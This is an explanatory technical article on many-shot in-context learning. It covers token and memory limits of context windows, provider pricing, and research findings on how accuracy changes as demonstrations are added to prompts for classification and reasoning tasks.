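# Many-shot in-context learning: forgetting, context-length limits and the alternatives to longer prompts

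## In-context learning, the context window and how many examples fit

In-context learning is when a language model performs a task by using examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and the prompt is the text a user gives the trained model. When a prompt contains a few solved cases of a task followed by an unsolved one, the model often completes the last case correctly, even if the task is newly invented.

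A demonstration, or shot, is a solved case in the prompt, made of an input and its correct output. Few-shot prompting uses a handful of demonstrations. Many-shot prompting uses dozens to thousands, and it became practical only when developers lengthened the prompts that their models accept. An alternative is to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the labelled examples so that its weights change, but that takes a training run and leaves a separate copy of the model to maintain. Putting the examples in a prompt avoids both. However, the prompt has a maximum length, and accuracy can level off or fall well before the prompt is full. Researchers disagree about why, and in particular about whether models forget earlier examples as later ones are added. A related practical question is whether the supervised knowledge in those examples, meaning whatever they can teach about the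 task, would be more useful in some form other than a longer prompt.

Suppose a bank wants to sort customers' messages by subject. A prompt with three demonstrations could look like this:

```
Message: Someone took my wallet on the train.      Category: lost or stolen card
Message: I added £50 and it never showed up.       Category: top up failed
Message: When will my new card get here?           Category: card arrival
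Message: I can't find my card anywhere.            Category:
```

The last line ends where the answer should go, and a capable model will continue it with "lost or stolen card". The three demonstrations show what an answer looks like (a short phrase from a fixed list, in lower case) and which messages go with which phrase. Some of the benefit of extra demonstrations comes just from showing what answers look like, because a model is unlikely to produce a category name it has never seen. For an arithmetic problem, the output might include the reasoning steps as well as the answer, which makes it a worked-solution demonstration.

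### Tokens, attention and the key-value cache

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text using a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and breaking up long ones. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The instructions, demonstrations and new query must all fit in it, and usually the answer must too.

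Inside the transformer, the design behind most current language models, tokens affect one another through attention. Each layer of the network has several attention heads working in parallel, and in each head every token has three lists of numbers: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To process the current token, the head compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. The weight on token j, out of n tokens, is

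wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) ÷ [exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₙ/√d)]

where d is the length of the vectors and q·kⱼ is their dot product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values, w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ.

The weights always add up to one, so each new token reduces the weights of the others. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40, although that token's score is still 2. This drop does not prove that the first token has stopped mattering. If the fourth token carries the same information as the first, the weighted sum hardly changes.

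A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a method for choosing how many demonstrations to use, describes the cache as holding a key and a value for each token at every layer and every head. If the demonstrations come first and the query last, the system can process the demonstrations once and reuse the result for every later query. Changing one word in the first demonstration prevents reuse for everything after it. Picking a fresh set of demonstrations for each query also prevents reuse, which *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) gives as an argument for a fixed set.

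### Four outcomes of adding demonstrations

Adding demonstrations can stop helping in four ways, and reports of a model "failing with long prompts" often don't specify which one occurred.

If the demonstrations don't fit in the context window, the service usually refuses the request. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini-robotics-er-1.6-preview input token limit doesn't match documentation*, quotes the error for a prompt that exceeded 131,072 tokens, although the model's documentation listed a limit of 1,048,576. The model never processed the prompt, so an error like this doesn't show how well it can learn from examples.

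Saturation is the range in which the demonstrations fit but adding more no longer raises accuracy. Bertsch and colleagues found that two large 2024 models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, reached it early when sorting requests into 151 categories. Decline is the range in which adding demonstrations lowers accuracy. In one of Ou and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, fell from 78% at 256 demonstrations to 67% at 1,024. Both terms describe how accuracy changes as demonstrations are added, without implying a cause.

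Forgetting in context means that an earlier demonstration loses its causal influence on the answer while still in the prompt. We can define the influence of demonstration i as p − p₋ᵢ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with all the demonstrations present, and p₋ᵢ is the same probability with demonstration i deleted. If the model forgets an early demonstration, this difference would shrink as later ones are added.

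This measure can mislead when examples repeat the same information. If the bank's prompt holds two hundred messages about missing cards, deleting one should change very little, even for a perfect learner. A fair test needs an early example whose information appears nowhere else in the prompt, such as the only example of a category.

An accuracy curve alone doesn't show which examples influence a model's answers. Accuracy may keep rising while the model ignores the first half of the prompt, because the second half is enough for the task. It may fall while every example keeps its influence, for instance because many of the examples have wrong labels. Another possibility is interference, where one set of examples affects answers that should depend on another set. If the bank's prompt also contained five hundred demonstrations for sorting insurance claims, the model might give a banking message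 an insurance label, even with the banking examples still in the prompt and still in use.

Truncation, where software removes text before the model processes it, is also called forgetting but is a separate problem. Google Cloud's *Long context* lists common practices from when windows were short, such as replacing earlier content with a summary when the window was nearly full, moving material to a searchable database, and filtering out text to save tokens. Chat applications may do something similar without telling the user. Android Authority reported one user's claim that the Gemini app "forgets" instructions after 25 to 30 messages because the conversation's working window is only about 16,000 tokens. Nobody has confirmed the figure, but if the claim is right, the lost instructions were no longer in the prompt, so the model couldn't have used them. Counting the tokens that reach the model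 would show whether text had been removed, which is one reason researchers prefer direct access to a model over a chat application.

The other is the loss of old skills during training, known as catastrophic forgetting. Training on a new task changes the weights and can destroy what they encoded before, so a model tuned on banking messages may get worse at translation. In-context learning can't do this damage because it doesn't change the weights. Removing the demonstrations from the prompt restores the model's original behavior exactly, whereas undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights.

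### How many examples fit

The context window sets a hard limit on the number of demonstrations. If the window holds W tokens, the instructions, query and answer together need r tokens, and a demonstration averages t tokens, then about (W − r)/t demonstrations fit. Bertsch and colleagues give average demonstration lengths and training-set sizes for the six datasets they tested. Five are classification tasks: TREC and its finer-grained version (questions, by the type of answer they ask for), NLU (commands to a digital assistant), Banking-77 (customers' messages to a bank) and Clinic-150 (requests on many subjects). The sixth, SAMSum, pairs chat conversations with written summaries. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, with r set to zero.

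| Dataset | Categories | Tokens per demonstration | Training examples | Examples that fit in 4,096 tokens | Tokens for the whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 22.7 | 5,452 | 180 | 124,000 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 23.7 | 5,452 | 172 | 129,000 |
| NLU | 68 | 20.7 | 19,286 | 197 | 399,000 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 27.4 | 10,003 | 149 | 274,000 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 22.3 | 15,250 | 183 | 340,000 |
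| SAMSum | none | 167.9 | 14,732 | 24 | 2,470,000 |

A context window of 4,096 tokens was standard not long ago. Meta's Llama-2 had one of that size in 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-3, which made few-shot prompting well known in 2020, had 2,048 tokens. A 2,048-token window holds 74 demonstrations from Banking-77, which has 77 categories, so at least three categories have no example. A 4,096-token window holds 149, just under two per category on average. If they are drawn at random, about eleven categories will still have no example, and more if some categories are more common than others. On tasks with many categories, these windows could therefore fill up before the model had seen an example of every possible answer.

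Developers then trained existing models further to accept longer prompts. Bertsch and colleagues tested variants of Llama-2 extended to about 32,000 and 80,000 tokens, enough for roughly 1,200 and 2,900 Banking-77 demonstrations. They found that accuracy on several datasets kept rising well past the original model's context limit.

These counts are estimates. They depend on the tokenizer, since a model with a larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, and non-English text often needs more. The averages leave out the longest 1% of demonstrations, which Bertsch and colleagues discarded, so the totals slightly underestimate the size of the full training sets. The query and the answer also use part of the context window. For Banking-77, setting aside 50 tokens for them reduces the number of demonstrations that fit from 149 to 147. A reasoning model, which is trained to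 write out extended reasoning before it answers, can need tens of thousands of tokens for its reasoning and answer.

### Memory and computing time

A prompt can be well within the window and still too large for the computer. The reason is mostly the key-value cache, and its size is easy to work out for a model whose design is public. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights and a window of about 128,000 tokens, has 32 layers. Each layer keeps keys and values for 8 heads, and each vector has 128 numbers, normally at two bytes apiece. With one key and one value per head, a single token needs

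2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

or about 0.13 megabytes. For 128,000 tokens that comes to 16.8 gigabytes. The weights of the model itself, at two bytes each, take about 16 gigabytes, so a full window doubles the memory that the model needs. One Banking-77 demonstration, some 110 characters of text, occupies 3.6 megabytes in the cache.

A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory has roughly 8 gigabytes left after the weights are loaded. Without allowing for any working space, that is enough for about 60,000 tokens, or some 2,200 Banking-77 demonstrations, which fill less than half the context window. Ou and colleagues hit a memory limit of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B at 1,024 demonstrations.

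Llama-3.1-8B needs relatively little cache memory because its 32 query heads per layer share 8 sets of keys and values, with four heads to a set. Llama-2-7B, an older model of about the same size, gives each of its 32 heads its own keys and values, so it needs four times as much cache per token. Its cache takes up about 42 gigabytes at 80,000 tokens, the context length of the extended version that Bertsch and colleagues used. Storing the numbers at one byte each instead of two halves the cache size for both models but may reduce accuracy.

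Computing time also grows with length, and faster than the cache does. In the first pass over a prompt, each token's query is compared with the key of every token before it, so a prompt of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons in each head. A prompt that fills Llama-2's 4,096 tokens needs 8.4 million. The whole Banking-77 training set, 67 times as long, needs 37.6 billion, about 4,500 times as many. Storing the scores from all these comparisons at once would exhaust memory long before the cache did, so current implementations compute them in small blocks and discard each block after use.

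The total time grows less steeply at first, because much of a model's work is multiplying each token by the weights, and this work grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. In Llama-3.1-8B, it takes about 16 billion operations per token, while attention takes about 524,000 operations for each earlier token, over all heads and layers. By these figures, the two are equal when a token has about 30,000 others before it. Below that point, doubling the prompt's length somewhat more than doubles the time, and far above it, the time nearly quadruples.

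The cache removes most of this computation for every query after the first, provided that the demonstrations stay the same. Each token of the query and the answer must still attend to all the stored tokens, and this computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. It is minor for an answer of two or three tokens, such as a category name, but a reasoning model that writes five thousand tokens before it answers must repeat it for each of them.

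### Windows and prices in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading commercial models had context windows of about a million tokens, about 250 times the size of Llama-2's. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a limit of 1,048,576 tokens for three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, released that November. Input and output, including the model's reasoning, share this limit, so a prompt that filled the window with demonstrations would leave no room for an answer. The same notes list million-token windows for models from DeepSeek and Meta.

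OpenAI divides its window differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with up to 922,000 for input and up to 128,000 for output. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists the same limits. Anthropic's latest general model is Claude Fable 5.2. For the previous version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

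Providers charge by the token, and some charge more per token for long prompts. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from October 2026, doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra from $10 to $20 per million tokens for prompts above 272,000 input tokens. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* shows a similar increase for an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from $2 to $4 above 200,000 tokens, but a single rate for each Gemini 4 model. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for earlier Claude models, promising in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* to charge the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Its current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, also lists one standard input price.

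| Model | Window in tokens | Input, per million tokens | Input for long prompts | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576, shared with output | $4 | no separate rate | $0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,048,576, shared with output | $3 | no separate rate | $0.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 (figure for Fable 5.1) | $8 | no separate rate | $0.20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, input up to 922,000 | $10 | $20 above 272,000 tokens | $1, or $2 for long prompts |
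| GPT-6.2 Astra (TrustList) | 1,050,000, input up to 922,000 | $8 | $16 above 272,000 tokens | $0.40, or $0.80 for long prompts |

The price for Gemini 4 Carbon took effect on December 1, 2026. Until the day before, a promotion had halved it.

At these rates, a single query with the whole Banking-77 training set in the prompt costs about $1.10 on Gemini 4 Carbon and $2.19 on Claude Fable 5.2, excluding the few tokens in the query and answer. On GPT-6.2 Astra it costs $4.39, because 274,000 tokens is just above the threshold where the price doubles, and the higher rate applies to the entire request. Leaving out fewer than a hundred of the 10,003 examples would cut the cost to about $2.18. A tokenizer that produced 1% fewer tokens would have the same effect, so there is good reason to count the tokens in a dataset near the threshold before sending it.

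Few users would pay the full price for every query, though. The cached input column shows what a provider charges for tokens whose keys and values it already holds. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists $10 per million tokens for writing to the cache of Fable 5.2 and $0.20 for reading from it. Ten thousand queries against the full set of Banking-77 demonstrations would cost about $21,900 without the cache and about $550 with it, as long as the stored copy doesn't expire between queries. The discount applies only if the demonstrations are identical and in the same order each time. Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen apply it automatically when prompts share an opening of at least 4,096 tokens, which is the size of Llama-2's entire window.

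For classification tasks like those in the table of datasets, the window is therefore no longer the tightest limit. All five training sets fit into a million tokens, and 1,048,576 tokens could hold about 38,000 Banking-77 examples, far more than the dataset contains. The window can still be too small for tasks with longer examples. Of SAMSum's 14,732 conversations, about 6,200 fit into Gemini 4's window and about 5,500 into the input that GPT-6.2 Astra accepts.

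## Accuracy on classification tasks as demonstrations are added

An entire classification dataset of ordinary size now fits in a prompt, so it matters whether the last few thousand examples still improve the answers. Bertsch and colleagues tested five models of about seven billion weights (the original Llama-2, its two long-window versions, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on the five classification datasets listed earlier. For each dataset, they shuffled the training examples ten times, used the first n from each shuffle as a prompt, and averaged accuracy over the ten prompts. They tested every prompt on the same 250 items. They also used constrained decoding, which restricts the output to valid category names, so a model could err only by choosing the wrong category.

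With the 80,000-token version of Llama-2, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points across the five datasets. We would expect some gain, because ten demonstrations can cover at most ten of the 151 categories in Clinic-150. The gain can't be explained by the model learning to write valid category names, because constrained decoding guaranteed those from the start. The table gives this model's results in more detail.

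| Dataset | Best accuracy | Accuracy with the most examples | Examples needed for 95% of the best | Most examples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75 | 2,000 |
| TREC-fine | 77.2% | 77.2% | 500 | 2,000 |
| NLU | 87.5% | 86.9% | 500 | 2,000 |
| Banking-77 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 750 | 1,750 |
| Clinic-150 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The longest prompt gave the best accuracy in 13 of the 25 combinations of five models and five datasets. In the other 12, it was at most 2.3 points below the best. With 250 test items, chance can move an accuracy of 85% by about two points, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a decline. Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 points in the test by Ou and colleagues described earlier, but here its accuracy with the longest prompt was at most 2.2 points below its best. The earlier drop must therefore have depended on the task or the prompt as well as the model.

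The fourth column gives what Bertsch and colleagues call the saturation point, which is a looser standard than a true plateau. On Clinic-150, 95% of the best accuracy is 84.9%, so a model at its saturation point could still gain more than four percentage points.

Accuracy generally saturated later on datasets with more categories. To find out whether the number of categories was the reason, the researchers removed a random half of them and repeated the test. The saturation point fell from 50% of the largest prompt to 23% on Clinic-150, but rose from 25% to 32% on TREC-fine. The number of categories has some effect, but it isn't enough to predict how many examples a task can use.

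Accuracy for the two much larger models in the study, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, levelled off early as the number of Clinic-150 demonstrations increased from 50 to 3,000. These runs did not use constrained decoding, and part of the initial gain came from the models producing fewer invalid category names. The number of invalid names kept falling after accuracy levelled off. These results are weaker evidence than the curves for the small models because both larger models date from 2024 and each went through the test set only once at each prompt size.

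### The order of the examples

Changing the order of the examples in a few-shot prompt can change the model's answers, but order matters less as demonstrations are added. Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the demonstrations and measured the percentage of predictions that changed. With 1,000 demonstrations, the percentage was less than half of what it was with 10 on every dataset.

Sorting the examples by category lowered accuracy by 25.7 points compared with a random order when the 32,000-token version of Llama-2 was given 1,169 examples from Clinic-150. Sorting made almost no difference in short prompts, since a prompt with about one example per category looks much the same either way. The researchers concluded that an example is more useful when the model reads it near examples of other categories, and they tested this idea further by restricting attention between demonstrations. Labelled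 data exported from a database may well arrive sorted by category, so using it in that order risks lowering accuracy.

In *LongICLBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop in performance with only 123 examples. These came from TacRED, a dataset about how the people and organizations in a sentence are connected, with three examples for each of its 41 relations. Grouping examples of the same relation lowered GPT-4-turbo's performance by 20.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 22.3%. ChatGLM3-6B, a far smaller model, lost only 3.3%.

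When the examples were grouped by relation, the small models Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B handled only the relations whose examples came at the end of the prompt, as would be expected if the earlier examples had lost their influence. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost accuracy regardless of where a relation's examples appeared, which forgetting the beginning of the prompt wouldn't explain.

### Tasks where longer prompts failed

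Li and colleagues built their benchmark to be hard. It has six datasets with between 28 and 174 categories, and it adds examples in rounds, with one example of every category in each round. They tested fifteen models with one to five rounds, or about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens depending on the dataset. Each dataset had 500 test items, spread evenly over the categories.

The hardest dataset, Discovery, consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to name the word or phrase that connects them. It has 174 of these connectives, so even one round of demonstrations, with one example per connective, takes up 10,000 tokens. The table compares Discovery with Banking-77, the easier dataset that Bertsch and colleagues also used. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

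| Model | Banking-77, 1 round | Banking-77, 3 rounds | Banking-77, 5 rounds | Discovery, 1 round | Discovery, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 73.5 | 82.0 | 84.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.0 | 62.2 | 26.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.8 | 82.2 | 70.4 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, 32,000 tokens | 30.2 | 72.0 | 77.2 | 0 | does not fit |

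Random guessing would score about 0.6% on Discovery, and every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro did hardly better than that at any prompt length. The task is learnable, since a fine-tuned model has reached 87%, but the dataset has at least 10,000 examples of each connective and the longest prompt contained five of each.

Li and colleagues took these results as a sign that the models couldn't process long, information-rich prompts. Bertsch and colleagues replied that models also do poorly on these tasks with short prompts. In their own tests, accuracy on Discovery was close to zero at every length and fell between 5 and 10 demonstrations, while accuracy on TacRED fell between 1 and 10. A prompt with ten demonstrations is short, so length doesn't explain these drops.

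This reply is convincing for Discovery but less so for Banking-77, where Bertsch and colleagues wrote that both papers had found similar improvement with more context. That is true of GPT-4-turbo and the small Llama-2 model. But GPT-4o lost ten points between the third and fourth rounds, when the prompt grew from 231 examples to 308 and still filled less than a tenth of the model's window. Claude 3 Opus fell from 62% to 26% between the third and fifth rounds. Neither model scored near zero with short prompts or was already declining there in a way that would explain the later drop.

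Some of these failures may be due to the scoring method. Another small model, Gemma-7B, got none of the 500 Banking-77 items right at any prompt length, though random guessing would get six or seven. It was probably writing something other than a category name, which constrained decoding prevents. The abrupt drops in Claude 3 Opus's accuracy could have a similar cause, because an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish malformed answers from wrong categories. Commercial services generally don't let users constrain the output the way Bertsch and colleagues did with open models.

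### Finding a similar example or using them all

A model could do well on Banking-77 by finding the demonstration most like the new message and copying its category. More demonstrations would then help by making a close match more likely, without the model needing to combine information from the whole prompt. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, devised a measure of how much performance on a task depends on such matches.

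The sample learning ratio compares a model's scores on two altered versions of each prompt, one without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the query and one without the 10% least similar. Similarity is measured with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. The ratio is the score without the least similar demonstrations divided by the score without the most similar, averaged over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. For example, if a model scores 80% without the least similar demonstrations and 64% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.25, and the similar demonstrations evidently helped more. A ratio of 1 means that removing either group had the same effect.

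Banking-77, Clinic-150 and the 50-category version of TREC all had high ratios. Mathematics, summarization and most other reasoning tasks had ratios close to 1. However, the most similar examples often share the query's category, so removing them may remove the correct answer from the prompt. Zou and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which they replaced the similar examples with dissimilar ones from the same categories. Classification still had the higher ratios, but by a smaller margin, so missing categories had probably caused part of the original effect.

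A ratio near 1 could mean either that the model learns something from every example or that it ignores them all. To tell these apart, the researchers compared prompts that grew by adding new examples with prompts that grew by repeating the first thousand tokens' worth. With Llama-3.1-70B, new examples beat repeated ones on mathematics and summarization. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on a word-sorting task, repeated examples did no worse than new ones, so the model had evidently learned nothing from the extra examples.

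The ManyICLBench benchmark has five tasks that depend on examples similar to the test input and eleven meant to depend on all the examples. The table gives average scores, out of 100, for five of the twelve models.

| Model | Similar-example tasks: 1,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | All-example tasks: 1,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 31.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
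| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 | 70.6 | 65.9 | 37.3 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 78.5 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-Large (123B) | 49.2 | 77.8 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

Scores on the similar-example tasks roughly doubled for most of these models by 64,000 tokens, while scores on the other tasks barely rose. The large gains from many-shot prompting in classification may therefore be weak evidence of gains on tasks where no single example contains the answer. Some classification tasks don't gain either. On GoEmotions, where the model assigns Reddit comments to 28 emotional categories, scores rose and fell without a trend. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the subjective labels. A very similar comment is a poor guide if another annotator would have labelled it differently.

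### Prompts that fill the context window

Bertsch and colleagues stopped at 1,750 examples on Banking-77. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, tested three times as many with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. They reported that accuracy rose steadily, then plateaued at about 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all. Accuracy varied by 2 to 3% across ten random orders at each size, so order still affects accuracy somewhat even in prompts this long.

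There is little evidence for a plateau at that point. Upasani and colleagues list prompts with one to five examples per category, then 50 and 70. Accuracy rose from 80.8% at 50 per category to 82.3% at 70, which is less than the spread between example orders. The levelling off could have begun anywhere after five per category, or 385 examples. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, the 80,000-token Llama-2 was within 5% of its best at 750 examples, about ten per category.

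The largest prompt, with 5,390 examples, fills the model's 128,000-token context window, and the prompt with 3,850 examples fills about 71% of it. Zou and colleagues found nearly the same capacity, 5,386 examples. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B, in the table above, fall by almost five points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the apparent plateau, new examples may therefore still help, but the model may also perform worse because the prompt is close to its limit. Repeating the test on a model with a million-token window would help to separate the two effects.

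The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, did better than the small one at first but lost accuracy with the largest set of demonstrations. Upasani and colleagues call this "over-conditioning", meaning roughly that the demonstrations constrain the model too strongly. Prompt length is a more likely explanation. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the earlier Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 78.5 to 65.6 on the similar-example tasks of ManyICLBench and from 54.4 to 18.6 on the other tasks. Most of the other tasks have much longer examples, so a 128,000-token prompt holds only a few hundred for mathematics or summarization. If too many examples caused the decline, accuracy on these tasks should have dropped last.

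Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 was trained too little on very long inputs, because the long documents in its final training stage averaged only about 38,000 tokens. Qwen2-72B, a model of similar size from another developer, lost no accuracy at 128,000 tokens. But a lack of longer training documents doesn't explain why the 70B Llama lost so much more accuracy than the 8B one, which went through the same kind of training.

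Upasani and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no instruction training. It reached only 33.9% with 3,850 examples and 35.9% with 5,390. On the same dataset, the two older long-window Llama-2 models that Bertsch and colleagues tested both scored above 80% with far fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues' use of constrained decoding probably explains much of the difference, since Upasani and colleagues describe no such restriction on the output. Comparing accuracies across the two studies without allowing for this would be a mistake.

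### Tasks with few categories and newer models

The curves that rise into the hundreds or thousands of examples all come from tasks with many categories. Tasks with fewer categories usually need fewer examples. Accuracy on TREC, which has six categories, levelled off at 75 examples. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, accuracy levelled off after 16 to 32 examples with two categories but was still rising at 128 with more than two.

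On some two-category tasks, performance eventually declines rather than levelling off as examples are added. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) gave seven models up to 160 examples and had them sort software requirements into functional ones, which state what a program should do, and non-functional ones, such as security. On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral-7B kept improving.

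However, these prompts used the examples most similar to each query, so the average demonstration was less relevant with 160 examples than with five. The decline could come from this drop in relevance as much as from the number of examples, and it doesn't contradict the flat curves that Bertsch and colleagues obtained with random examples.

In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small open models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with two or three possible answers. A few examples representing each answer worked about as well as larger sets, or better, although the results varied with the model and dataset. With a single example, most models' accuracy depended considerably on which answer the example illustrated.

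In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found more erratic curves when they gave five models between zero and eight examples for sorting news articles into four subjects. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a subject's articles the model finds with how often it is right when it names that subject. GPT-4o-mini did best with eight examples. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, but scored 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B did best with no examples, at 0.91, and fell to 0.64 with two.

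The design makes these swings difficult to interpret. One, two or three examples can't cover four subjects, so a prompt of that size may steer the model toward the subjects it shows. Dwivedi and Soni also ordered the examples by subject, which badly hurt accuracy in the longer prompts of Bertsch and colleagues and of Li and colleagues. An early version of the program that extracted category names from the answers missed many valid ones, and correcting it raised some of the 70B model's scores by up to 206%.

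Results for recent frontier models are scarce, and the closest are for images. *QCalEval* (2026), a benchmark of plots from the calibration of quantum computers, includes a test of how well 17 models classify a plot after seeing zero to five labelled examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 44.4 to 84.7, and that of the open model Gemma 4 31B rose from 49.2 to 81.5. All five Qwen3.5 models tested peaked at one example and then declined. Even the largest, with 397 billion weights, declined, and its peak of 34.9 was the lowest of the five.

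Five examples are far fewer than many-shot prompting uses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a generation older than Gemini 4. Most measurements with hundreds or thousands of classification examples come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Current models probably have higher zero-shot accuracy, which would leave less to gain from adding examples, but they may also perform better when the context window is nearly full. It is therefore uncertain whether Claude Fable 5.2, given the same 3,000 demonstrations, would level off as early as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did.

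## Accuracy on reasoning tasks as worked solutions are added

Unlike a bank customer's message, a geometry problem rarely has a close match among the demonstrations whose answer the model can copy. To benefit from examples, the model has to take a method from them and apply it to a different figure. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested whether longer prompts help with this, using up to 128 worked solutions. (CoT-ICL is short for chain-of-thought in-context learning.)

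The experiments covered four models without extended reasoning (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) and four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 685B). The mathematics problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems in subjects such as geometry and number theory. A third dataset, DetectiveQA, asks questions about detective novels and supplies the evidence the model must reason from. Each demonstration contained a question, the dataset's own solution and the final answer. A program extracted the model's answer and marked it correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

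A geometry solution can be about 800 tokens long, about 30 times the length of a Banking-77 example. At that length, 128 solutions take up about 105,000 tokens, close to the Qwen models' limit of 131,000.

### Models with and without extended reasoning

The models without extended reasoning improved steadily on classification, as in earlier studies, but their accuracy on reasoning tasks was unstable and often fell as the prompt grew. Even Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on mathematics, so small size doesn't explain the problem. All four reasoning models improved on mathematics.

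But the declines may be small. Chung and colleagues plotted the smaller models' results on a scale that shows the direction of a change but not its size. A repeat with new demonstrations gives ordinary accuracies, averaged over five random orders. On geometry, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 58.4% with 16 solutions to 57.4% with 90, a drop smaller than the spread between orders. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%, with a standard deviation between orders of up to eight points. These results show more clearly that accuracy varies with the order of the demonstrations than that it declines as more are added.

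To test whether extended reasoning itself caused the difference, the researchers gave the Qwen3 models the same 128 solutions with thinking mode on and off.

| Model | Thinking | Geometry | Number theory | DetectiveQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | on | 73.07% | 91.30% | 72.73% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 65.76% | 88.15% | 72.73% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 67.01% | 84.63% | 69.48% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 62.63% | 79.81% | 66.88% |

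Thinking helped in five of the six comparisons, but we would expect it to help with mathematics even without examples in the prompt. Showing that thinking lets a model use the examples would require comparing both modes at several prompt sizes and finding that accuracy rises more steeply with thinking on.

With thinking on, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 solutions to 73.07% with 128, while the model wrote 24.02% fewer thinking tokens. Chung and colleagues suggest that it had learned the procedures and needed less reasoning. Accuracy was still 65.14% with 64 solutions, so the net gain came between 64 and 128. The number theory results are better evidence of steady improvement. Averaged over five orderings of the solutions, the same model scored 86.3%, 88.1%, 88.9% and 91.2% with 16, 32, 64 and 128 solutions.

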